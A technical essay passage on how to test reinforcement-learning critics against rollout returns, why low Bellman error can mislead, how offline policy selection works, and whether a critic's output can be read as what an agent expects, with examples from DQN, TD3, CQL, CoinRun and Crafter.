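The test has to run the same policy that the critic evaluates. Suppose a policy receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, for a discounted return of 100 at γ = 0.99. If exploration noise adds a 1% chance of ending the episode at each step, the average return falls to 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50. A perfect critic for the noiseless policy would then appear to overestimate by about 50.

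The measured error also depends on which states are tested. If a critic is accurate in the states its current policy visits but 20 too high in states that only older policies reached, its mean error is 0 on new episodes and 10 on a replay buffer with equal numbers of both kinds of state. Testing on new episodes shows how well the critic predicts the agent's returns, while testing on the buffer shows more about the errors that enter its training targets. Testing only the policy's preferred actions tends to give a higher mean error than testing random actions, because the policy favours actions that the critic overrates.

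Time limits can make an accurate critic appear to overestimate. If the simulator stops every episode after 1,000 steps, a state at step 900 has only 100 rewards left. At γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 per step, those rewards add up to 63, but a critic trained to ignore the time limit should output 100. Fujimoto and colleagues avoided this problem by running 1,000 further steps from each sampled state. In this example, the rewards after those steps would add only about 0.004.

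Another option is to add the critic's own discounted output at the point where the run stops, but this brings part of the critic's error back into the comparison. If the critic is 10 too high everywhere and the discount factor is 0.99, a test that stops after 100 steps would measure an error of only 10 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), or about 6.3. Discarding unfinished episodes can also bias the result, since those may be the episodes in which the agent survived longest. An episode that ends because the task is over has no missing rewards to replace.

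Random returns add noise to every difference. In the earlier example of an action that earns 0 or 8 with equal probability, a perfect critic outputs 4. With one run per state, the differences average 0 but have a standard deviation of 4, which comes entirely from the returns. Averaging 100 runs per state reduces the standard deviation to 0.4. One run from each of many states is enough to estimate the mean error, but measuring the spread of the critic's errors requires repeated runs from the same state.

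### A check that needs no episodes

If no reward exceeds r_max, no return can exceed

r_max/(1 − γ)

The same formula with the smallest reward gives a lower limit. Any output outside this range is wrong, whatever the policy. If a task really ends within H more steps and the rewards are not negative, the upper limit falls to r_max(1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ). With 50 steps left, a largest reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the upper limit is about 39.5 instead of 100. For a task whose only reward is a 1 at the end, it is 1. Bonuses in the critic's targets count as rewards when calculating these limits.

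A critic's output can be inaccurate even when it is within the limits. An output outside them doesn't show that the policy is bad, since some of the Atari agents that van Hasselt and colleagues trained in 2018 played reasonably well despite impossible value estimates.

### Why a small Bellman error isn't enough

The Bellman error is easy to compute from recorded transitions, but it largely cancels errors shared by consecutive states. With γ = 0.99, a critic that is 10 too high everywhere has a Bellman error of 10 − 0.99 × 10 = 0.1. If the errors instead alternate between +1 and −1 from one state to the next, the Bellman error has magnitude 1 + 0.99 = 1.99. The second critic's errors are one tenth as large as the first's, but its Bellman error is about twenty times larger.

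Fujimoto and colleagues also show how to calculate the value error from the Bellman errors. If ε₀, ε₁, ε₂ and so on are the Bellman errors along the policy's route, the value error at the start is

Δ = E[ε₀ + γε₁ + γ²ε₂ + …]

For the constant error, this gives 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. For the alternating errors, the positive and negative terms largely cancel and leave 1. The formula depends on the signs of the Bellman errors, but training and evaluation usually remove them by squaring the errors or taking their absolute values. The formula also requires every transition on the policy's path, and a tester who had those could calculate the returns directly.

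In one experiment, Fujimoto and colleagues trained critics for a fixed policy on a single complete episode of 1,000 steps, so no relevant transition was missing. They compared direct minimisation of the Bellman error, the Monte Carlo method and fitted Q-evaluation, which trains the critic towards targets from a slowly updated copy of itself:

| Training method | HalfCheetah: Bellman error | HalfCheetah: value error | Ant: Bellman error | Ant: value error |
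|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct minimisation | 0.41 | 23.39 | 0.42 | 16.02 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.76 | 8.89 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Monte Carlo | 2.76 | 2.75 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

In HalfCheetah, the method with the lowest Bellman error had the highest value error. In Ant, the methods ranked in the same order on both measures. Bellman error can therefore rank critics correctly, but a tester who sees only the Bellman error can't tell whether it has.

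The mismatch grew when the data came from a noisier policy than the one under evaluation. On the noisiest Humanoid data, direct minimisation reached a mean squared Bellman error of 0.07, but its value error was 63% of the average true value. Fitted Q-evaluation had a mean squared Bellman error of 484 but a value error of only 10%. However, its values diverged in several HalfCheetah runs, which the researchers left out of their averages.

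The Bellman error was more useful for comparing critics trained with the same method, as long as the test data came from the evaluated policy. Among critics that minimised it directly, its correlation with value error ranged from 0.74 to 0.99 across the five tasks. On test data from a slightly noisier policy, the correlation ranged from −0.46 to −0.83, so critics with lower Bellman errors tended to be less accurate.

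### Level, differences and ranking

A critic can be accurate in one respect and inaccurate in another. Suppose three actions are truly worth 10, 8 and 3:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | What the critic gets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 10 | 8 | 3 | |
| Critic A | 60 | 58 | 53 | Differences and ranking |
| Critic B | 40 | 20 | 5 | Ranking only |
| Critic C | 8.9 | 9.1 | 3 | Approximate level |

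An agent that always takes the highest-rated action chooses correctly with critics A and B, but not with critic C. An agent like SAC gives better-rated actions a higher probability depending on the size of the differences, so critic B would make it favour action 1 too strongly. Predicting a return, or comparing an output with a fixed cost, requires the right level, which critics A and B don't provide. The level matters less for choosing actions. In van Hasselt's grid world, for example, Double Q-learning had a better policy than Q-learning even though its estimate for the start was hardly more accurate.

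Adding a constant to the estimated value of every action in a state doesn't change which action ranks highest there, even if the constant differs between states. However, it can change the ranking one step earlier. Suppose one action leads to state B and is worth 15, while another leads to state C and is worth 20. If every estimate in B is 10 too high and γ is 0.9, bootstrapping raises the estimate for the first action to 24, so the agent goes to B instead of C.

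Checking a small difference between two actions' values takes far more rollouts than checking the value of either one. Suppose two actions are worth 50 and 49.5, and the returns of each have a standard deviation of 10. Sixteen rollouts of one action estimate its value with a standard error of 2.5, or 5% of the value. Estimating the difference with a standard error of 0.25, or half the difference, takes 3,200 independent rollouts of each action. Enough rollouts to confirm that a critic's values are about right may therefore be too few to show whether it ranks the top two actions correctly.

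### Action-gap operators

Some training rules deliberately change the values of worse actions. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) studies the difference in value between the best and second-best actions. If this gap is small, a small error can make the agent choose the wrong one.

They illustrate the problem with an agent that can repeatedly choose whether to eat cake. Eating gives a reward of 1 but has a 50% chance of moving the agent permanently to a bad state. Not eating gives no reward and leaves the state unchanged. The bad state's value is low enough that eating once and then never again has an expected return of −ε, slightly less than the 0 from never eating.

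With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, Q* for eating is −0.1, because Q* is the expected return when the agent acts optimally after the first action. But if an error of more than 0.1 makes eating look better, the agent will eat at every opportunity, which is worth −0.1/(1 − 0.45), or about −0.18. Bellemare and colleagues therefore compute the critic's target as if the agent will repeat any action that leaves the state unchanged. The value for eating becomes −0.18, and the gap grows from 0.1 to 0.18.

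Advantage learning, which Baird proposed in 1999, increases the gap in every state. In the version that Bellemare and colleagues use, the new target is

ordinary target − α[maxᵦ Q(s, b) − Q(s, a)]

where b ranges over the actions and α is at least 0 but below 1. The subtraction is zero for the action with the highest output and larger for actions further below it. Once the values settle, each gap is 1/(1 − α) times its true size. If two actions are worth 10 and 9.5 and α is 0.9, the critic outputs 10 and 5. Its output for the second action is 4.5 too low by design, yet the best action and its value are correct.

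Bellemare and colleagues prove that a family of such rules preserves the best value in each state and keeps worse actions below it, if the critic can represent its values exactly, as a table can. One rule in this family updates an output only when the update would affect the agent's choice, so the final outputs for worse actions can depend on their initial values.

The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but the method also helped DQN. In 60 Atari games with randomly delayed controls, advantage learning did significantly better than DQN in 37 and significantly worse in one. In one episode of Space Invaders, it had larger action gaps and lower value estimates than DQN. The researchers considered the lower estimates more realistic and suggested that larger gaps reduce maximization bias, which is strongest when action values are close together. They did not test this explanation separately.

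### Ranking whole policies

A developer who trains many policies on a fixed dataset may have to choose one without running any of them. An obvious method is to compare the critics' outputs at the start of an episode. This works even if every output is too high, as long as the overestimation is similar for all policies. But if two policies have true returns of 50 and 30, and their critics overestimate these by 10 and 40, the estimates are 60 and 70, and the worse policy ranks higher.

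Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested this approach with 256 policies per task. A quarter of the policies were trained by imitation, half by CRR and a quarter by D4PG. CRR imitates recorded actions but favours those with high estimated values, while D4PG directly maximises the critic's output. All three methods used the same update rule for the critic. The researchers then ran each policy for 100 episodes to measure its actual value.

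The critics overestimated on every task, most for D4PG and least for imitation. D4PG produced the worst policies in the humanoid tasks, though they seemed to be the best. Of the three methods, only D4PG does nothing to keep its policy close to the data.

Paine and colleagues then used fitted Q-evaluation to train a new critic for each finished policy on the same dataset, which greatly reduced overestimation. They compared the policies' ranking by estimated value with their ranking by actual return, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was above 0.9 in most tasks for the imitation and CRR policies, but it stayed low for D4PG in the humanoid tasks. Training a new critic removes errors that the actor exploited in the old one, but the new critic still has no data about actions missing from the dataset.

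The average temporal-difference error ranked policies poorly. Even an accurate measure of a critic's errors wouldn't show whether its policy is good, since a critic can estimate a bad policy's value exactly.

*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) trained offline agents to control how long buses wait at stops. The critics' average outputs were below the actual returns, but the rank correlation between them was 0.67. The policies fell into a high-return group and a low-return group, and the critics' outputs distinguished the two well. This doesn't mean the critics could identify the best policy within the high-return group, because two equally large groups with perfect separation and a random order inside each would give a correlation of about 0.75.

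Selection methods should also be compared with random choice. *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (2021) found that choosing policies at random for online testing was competitive with other selection methods. Five random picks from a large set have a 67% chance of including a policy from the best fifth. In Paine and colleagues' tests, the best of the five top-ranked imitation or CRR policies was often almost as good as the best policy overall, so a critic can do better than chance under favourable conditions.

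### When nobody can run the policy

Without rollouts, a tester can still check whether the critic's estimates fall within the limits on possible returns and compare them with recorded returns from episodes the critic didn't train on. This comparison is fair only if the critic evaluates the behaviour policy, because the recorded returns measure that policy's value, not the value of a new policy that acts differently.

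Importance sampling corrects for this difference by giving more weight to recorded episodes that the new policy would be more likely to produce. Its estimates become very noisy over long episodes. If the recorded behaviour chose between two actions at random and the new policy always chooses the first, only about one in a million 20-step episodes matches the new policy. Paine and colleagues note that such methods are also hard to apply to continuous actions. Learning a model of the environment and running the policy inside it avoids these weights, but errors in the model bias the result.

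Fitted Q-evaluation avoids both problems but has its own settings, such as network size and learning rate. Zhang and Jiang (2021), in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this a "chicken-and-egg situation" because a developer must choose evaluation settings before choosing training settings. They developed selection methods without such settings and found them effective in Atari games. In continuous tasks, where poor critics reduced performance, they combined their approach with off-policy evaluation. Researchers are still studying how to choose between evaluation methods, as in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (2026).

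Repeating the evaluation with different settings or random seeds can reveal that an estimate is unreliable. Agreement between the results is weaker evidence that the estimate is reliable, because all the critics lack the same data. It also helps to check whether the dataset contains actions similar to those the policy would take, both in the recorded states and in the states they lead to.

A critic can fit every recorded transition and still be wrong, so Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that no accuracy measure based on an incomplete off-policy dataset can work in every case. When limited testing is possible, Paine and colleagues suggest using the offline ranking to choose a few policies and then running those in the real environment.

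## Does a critic's output state what the agent expects?

When a critic outputs 7 for some state, it is natural to report that the agent expects a return of 7. This report relies on three premises:

1. Training: the designers trained the critic to output the expected return of the agent's policy.
2. Accuracy: at this input, the output is within a known distance of that expected return.
3. Use: the output guides the agent's actions the way an expectation would.

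When all three hold, the critic's output describes the agent and roughly predicts what the agent will receive. Any one can fail while the other two hold.

### How each premise can fail

An observer can check the training premise by working out which output would minimise the training loss if the data were unlimited and the network could fit anything. For a critic that learns from full returns with a squared error, that output is the expected return. For some other methods it is not, and more data would not close the gap. CQL's loss includes a penalty that pushes a state's value below the expected return wherever the agent's policy differs from the one that collected the data. Advantage learning is designed to lower the outputs for worse actions, and implicit Q-learning fits the value of a policy that the finished actor doesn't follow.

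The accuracy premise requires a known error at this input, which an average over many inputs doesn't provide. In the earlier four-state rollout example, the critic's output was 2 too high on average but 10 too high in one state. If a state is unlike any the testers sampled, the observer has no measured error to rely on, even if the output happens to be right.

The use premise concerns how the number affects choices. Someone who expects an action to earn 7 and is indifferent to risk would choose it over a guaranteed 6 but not over a guaranteed 8. So an observer can ask whether changing the output would change the action, and whether the agent would switch once a guaranteed reward exceeded the output. A Q-learning agent compares its critic's outputs to choose an action, so changing them can change what it does. A PPO agent doesn't use its critic when it acts, because a separate output supplies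 the action probabilities.

### Mistaken expectations

Defenders of the simple reading can reply that a mistaken expectation is still an expectation. A traveller who expects a train at 9:00 and boards it at 9:20 still expected it at 9:00. On this view, the overestimates that van Hasselt and colleagues measured for DQN in 49 Atari games show only that the agent had false expectations.

The reply is right about how people use the word, but it gives up the premise that the estimate is accurate, and without that premise the output can't be used to predict the return. A friend who wants to meet the train needs to know how far off the traveller's guesses usually are. Likewise, an output of 7 may correctly describe the agent's estimate but provide very little information about the return.

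Without accuracy, something else has to make the critic's output the agent's expectation, and training alone can't do this. Suppose an engineer trains a separate network to predict an agent's returns from the agent's logs and never connects it to the agent. The network meets the training premise and may be very accurate, but we wouldn't call its output the agent's own expectation, because the agent never acts on it. A Q-learning agent does act on its critic's output, so the argument now depends on the use premise.

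A number that guides an agent's choices isn't always what the agent expects. A cautious buyer may expect a used car to last ten years but refuse to pay for more than seven. An observer who inferred her expectation from her choices would be wrong by three years. A critic's training target helps to distinguish an expectation from a cautious estimate, because it shows whether the designers built caution into the number.

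### Roulette

Van Hasselt's Q-learning values for roulette are the best case for reading a critic's output as a mistaken expectation. The values are about $22.65 for every bet and $0 for walking away. They are badly inaccurate, since a single bet loses about 5 cents on average and betting forever has a discounted loss of a little over $1.

The use premise does better, although the experiment didn't test it directly. Van Hasselt updated all 171 actions in every trial, so he never used the learned values to choose a bet. But an agent that took the highest-valued action would keep betting. If the casino offered it money to leave the table, and it compared the offer with its learned values, it would refuse $20 and accept $25. An agent that really expected to win $22.65 would make the same choices.

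### A value of 1,000 where the limit is 100

The 2018 Atari study by van Hasselt and colleagues offers indirect evidence of a similar case. Some Q-learning variants combined estimates of around 1,000 with reasonably good play, but each point in the plots pairs a median of the largest estimates with a median of the scores, both taken over 57 games. The plots therefore don't show that any single network had impossible values and played well. Van Hasselt and colleagues also inferred from the scores that the ranking of actions was preserved.

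A critic can rank actions correctly even when its values are impossible, so an agent could still play well with such a critic. Good play would then support the claim that the agent ranks the better action first.

The claim that an Atari agent expects 1,000 needs more support. The agent never chooses between playing on and taking a guaranteed reward, so we can't observe whether it would refuse 150 to stop playing. The roulette learner, however, has an alternative with a fixed value, so the level of its estimates matters.

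### An actor without its critics

TD3 and SAC use their critics to train an actor. After training, a developer can delete both critics without changing how the actor chooses actions.

Suppose TD3's two critics output 50 and 47 for the actor's chosen action. We could say the agent expects 50, because TD3 trains the actor on the first critic, or 47, because TD3 uses the smaller output in the targets. An observer might also take the average, 48.5. We can't use the finished agent's behaviour to choose between these numbers, because changing any of them has no effect on how the agent acts.

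The critics affected the actor's behaviour during training. If the first critic had given other actions higher values, the actor would have learned to take them, so the critics' outputs help explain how the actor came to act as it does. The actor's hidden layers may contain some estimate of future reward, but the critics' outputs don't show how large that estimate is.

### Conservative and optimistic critics

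In the earlier CQL example, the critic estimated a state's value at 7.75 when the correct value was 10. A CQL agent acts on such estimates, so the use premise can hold, but the training premise fails by design. An engineer who posts a 10-tonne limit on a bridge may expect the bridge to hold 20 tonnes, and she knows both figures. The CQL agent has only the equivalent of the posted limit, because its training never produced an unpenalised estimate.

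It is more accurate to say that, with a penalty strength of 1, the agent acts as if the state were worth 7.75 than to say that it expects 7.75. Even if the agent has no other estimate, treating this one as its expectation would mean that the designer's choice of penalty determines what the agent expects. With the same data and targets, doubling the penalty strength to 2 lowers the estimate to 5.5.

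An optimistic agent sometimes stores an action's average reward as well as the score it uses to choose. In the earlier example of two actions, the agent chose action B because B's score was 0.9, but it also stored B's average reward of 0.4. The average is the better candidate for what the agent expects, and an observer can read it directly.

A critic's output no longer shows how much task reward the agent expects if the designer adds exploration bonuses to the critic's targets. An output of 12 might then consist of 5 from the task and 7 from future bonuses, and the critic doesn't store the two parts separately. An observer can still call 12 an expectation if "return" includes the bonuses, but this return shrinks as the agent explores, even if the task's rewards stay the same. A designer can keep the two estimates separate by training one critic on rewards and another on bonuses.

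### Attribution in CoinRun

Interpretability researchers use attribution to divide a network's output among the features that contributed to it. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) applied this method to a PPO agent that plays CoinRun, a video game in which the agent must avoid obstacles and collect a coin at the end of each level.

They write the critic's output as V(x) = F(A(x)), where A(x) is the activity of a hidden layer for the image x and F is the rest of the network. The method raises this activity from zero to its actual level and adds up how much each part raises or lowers the output along the way. Apart from small numerical errors, the contributions add up to

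V(x) − F(0)

If F(0) is 0.80 and the critic's output is 0.95, the contributions total 0.15. A coin might contribute 0.20 and a nearby buzzsaw −0.05. The total would still be 0.15 if the agent were certain to fail, because the calculation doesn't use the true return. Attribution therefore explains the critic's learned output, including its errors.

Hilton and colleagues found two such errors. In one, the output jumped from 95% to 98% for a single time step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. In the other, it fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw. Neither error lasted long enough to affect the agent's behaviour.

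These percentages depend on both the agent's chance of collecting the coin and how long it takes to get there, because the coin is the only reward and the discount factor is 0.999 per step. If the agent is certain to reach the coin in 51 steps, a perfectly accurate critic outputs about 95%. The missing 5% comes from discounting, not from a chance of failure.

To find errors, Hilton and colleagues looked for time steps with an unusually high or low advantage, as estimated by GAE. This works well for sudden errors but, like the Bellman error, largely misses an error that all states share. Finding such an error would require comparing the critic's outputs with how often and how quickly the agent collected the coin.

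They also tested whether the features they had identified affect behaviour. They edited the network so that its later layers ignored the buzzsaw feature, then ran it on 10,000 levels. The agent lost 12.76% of levels to buzzsaws, up from 0.37% before the edit, while losses to enemies hardly changed. When they instead made buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it lost 32.20% of levels to them, so the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

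The critic's output and the action probabilities come from the same network and share every layer except the last. The edit changed both, so it shows that the agent uses the buzzsaw feature to choose actions, but not that it uses the value output.

The contributions of individual features also need careful interpretation. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If seeing the end should raise the output by 2 points, the network could add 1 for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The outputs would be similar, but in the second network walls would seem to predict a lower return.

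### Interventions on the image and the game

A saliency map is a heatmap of the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), Atrey, Clary and Jensen collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used such maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then tested several explanations by changing the game. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, a map highlighted a gap in the wall, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at gaps. When they moved the bricks sideways, the highlighting didn't reliably follow the gap. In Amidar, a maze game, the maps highlighted the displayed score. Different changes to the score reduced the agent's rewards by different amounts, but the maps stayed much the same.

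They conclude that saliency maps can suggest explanations but can't confirm them. Their experiments concerned explanations of behaviour, not the accuracy of value estimates, but the same caution applies to a saliency map of a critic's output. A coin can affect the output without the output representing an expectation of collecting it.

In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) used interventions to study a PPO critic. Their agent plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, and earns a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements. Gaining health adds 0.1 to the reward, and losing health subtracts 0.1. The researchers changed one part of the agent's observation, kept the rest fixed, and checked whether the critic's outputs followed the order that the game's rules suggest.

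The agent can collect a diamond only if it has an iron pickaxe, so the state with both should have a higher value than the three states that lack one or both. The critic gave that state the highest value in 95.61% of 3,483 cases, compared with 25% for a random order. It gave a ripe plant, which the agent can eat, a higher value than an unripe one in 99.31% of cases.

This is good evidence that the critic's output depends on combinations of features and doesn't just rise whenever a diamond is visible. But a critic can rank states correctly and still give them the wrong values. A ripe plant raised the output by 0.652 on average. Eating it for the first time earns 1, but an unripe plant may ripen later, so the correct difference is probably less than 1. Only rollouts from the ripe and unripe versions of the state could show whether 0.652 is right.

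Editing an input can also break the correlations a critic normally relies on. The agent can't see which achievements it has already completed, and its critic uses the inventory as a substitute. Swapping an early inventory for a late one lowered the output in both early and late scenes for 89.06% of episode pairs. This makes sense in ordinary play, where an agent with many tools has usually collected most of its rewards. But removing a tool by editing the state doesn't make the reward for building it available again. The critic may still output a higher value, which can be correct on average for ordinary states that look the same but wrong for the edited one.

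### Negative values and lava

The Crafter agent also shows how easily an observer can read a motive into a value. The agent ended 69.0% of 10,000 test episodes by walking into lava, which carries no reward penalty. Naderi and colleagues found that the critic's output was negative just before 71.84% of these endings. They suggest that the agent recognised its health would soon decline and chose to end the episode.

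A negative output can't have directly caused the agent to step into the lava, because a PPO agent doesn't use its critic to choose actions. But it could have reinforced the behavior during training. If the critic outputs −0.1 and the agent then walks into lava, ending the episode with no further reward, the return is 0.1 higher than the critic's estimate, so PPO makes walking into lava more likely. This would happen even if the −0.1 were wrong.

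When Naderi and colleagues trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, the behaviour disappeared. This supports their view that the original rewards made ending the episode attractive. It doesn't show whether the critic's negative outputs were accurate, and in more than a quarter of the lava deaths, the output beforehand wasn't negative.

### Expected returns and expected events

People usually expect events, such as a win or a late train, but a critic outputs only an estimate of total reward. An output of 7 could mean seven rewards of 1, or two rewards of 1 and a 50% chance of a reward of 10.

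*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) argues that no method can recover the expected events from the learned values after training. The proof uses a task with two routes that both earn 2. The value at the start is 2 whichever route the agent will take, so no method can infer the route from that value.

Yau and colleagues' proof covers tasks with more than one optimal policy, but they draw a broader conclusion. An observer with the policy and a simulator can run the agent to see which route it takes. This shows what will happen, but Yau and colleagues want to know which future events contributed to the learned value. The two can differ if the training data were poor or the learning method was biased.

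Their solution is to record the events during training. Alongside each value, the agent learns a "belief map" H, which contains the expected discounted number of future visits to every state-action pair. For Q-learning, the update is

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[1(s, a) + γH(s′, a*) − H(s, a)]

Here 1(s, a) adds one visit to the current pair, and a* is the action with the highest value in the next state. This is the Q-learning update with visits in place of rewards. If both tables start at zero, multiplying each expected visit by its reward and summing gives exactly Q(s, a) throughout training.

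The belief map also reproduces the critic's mistakes. Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of experience, and it stopped drawing cards too early. Its map gave too much weight to going bust after drawing a card, so in this case an observer can tell what the agent wrongly expected.

The same reasoning applies to the roulette values. Van Hasselt didn't record a belief map, but one that tracked each bet's payout would have had to match the value of $22.65. At a discount factor of 0.95, the expected discounted visits add up to at most 20 bets, so the map would have implied an average profit of at least $1.13 per $1 bet. A $1 bet actually loses about 5 cents on average.

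These guarantees hold only when values are stored in a table. Deep networks start from random values, so the map and the critic may not agree. Yau and colleagues still obtained informative maps with DQN, but they note that the method works best on small problems and that a faulty map could lead an observer to misread an agent's intention.

### Probes for value

A probe is a small model trained to predict some quantity from another network's hidden activity. Probes can find information about value even in an agent that has no critic. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) applied probes to models that control robots from images and written instructions, and found a signal resembling value. The signal could separate high-value from low-value moments even when the task and time step were the same.

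However, the signal was about as strong in DINOv2 and CLIP, two image models that don't control robots. An image can contain evidence of how close a task is to completion, and any network that represents the image well may preserve this evidence. So a successful probe doesn't show that a robot's policy uses the evidence. The probe also isn't a value function in the sense of the Bellman equation, as noted in the study.

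*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) uses a probe's estimates to train the language model that the probe reads. For the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, a linear probe had a mean absolute error of 0.124 and a correlation of 0.834. The correlation doesn't measure the level of the estimates, since adding 0.3 to each would leave it unchanged. The probe affects the model's future behaviour through training, as a PPO critic does, but it doesn't choose the next word.

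Other probes are used to detect something closer to expected events. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and trained probes to predict concepts attached to individual squares of the board. Those probes don't estimate value, so their results don't support or contradict a critic's output.

None of these methods replaces a comparison with returns, such as the one that Kazemnejad and colleagues made for a language model's critic.

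### Facts needed to read an output

Someone who wants to interpret an output of 7 needs five facts about the critic. The answers here describe an imaginary TD3 agent:

| Fact | Example |
|---|---|
| Training target | Discounted reward of the current policy, with γ = 0.99 and a little noise on the actions |
| Bias corrections | The smaller of two critics' outputs goes into the target |
| Data coverage | The replay buffer contains many similar states and actions |
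| Rollout error | In 1,000 similar states, the output was 0.4 too high on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 |
| Role in action choice | The critic trained the actor, but the finished agent doesn't consult it |

With these answers, combining the critic's output with its measured error gives a best estimate of 6.6 for the expected return. In most similar states, the true value would lie between about 3.6 and 9.6, though a single episode's return could fall well outside this range if outcomes depend on chance. The last row shows that the agent would have chosen the same action if the critic had output 70, so it would be wrong to say that the agent chose it because it expected 7.
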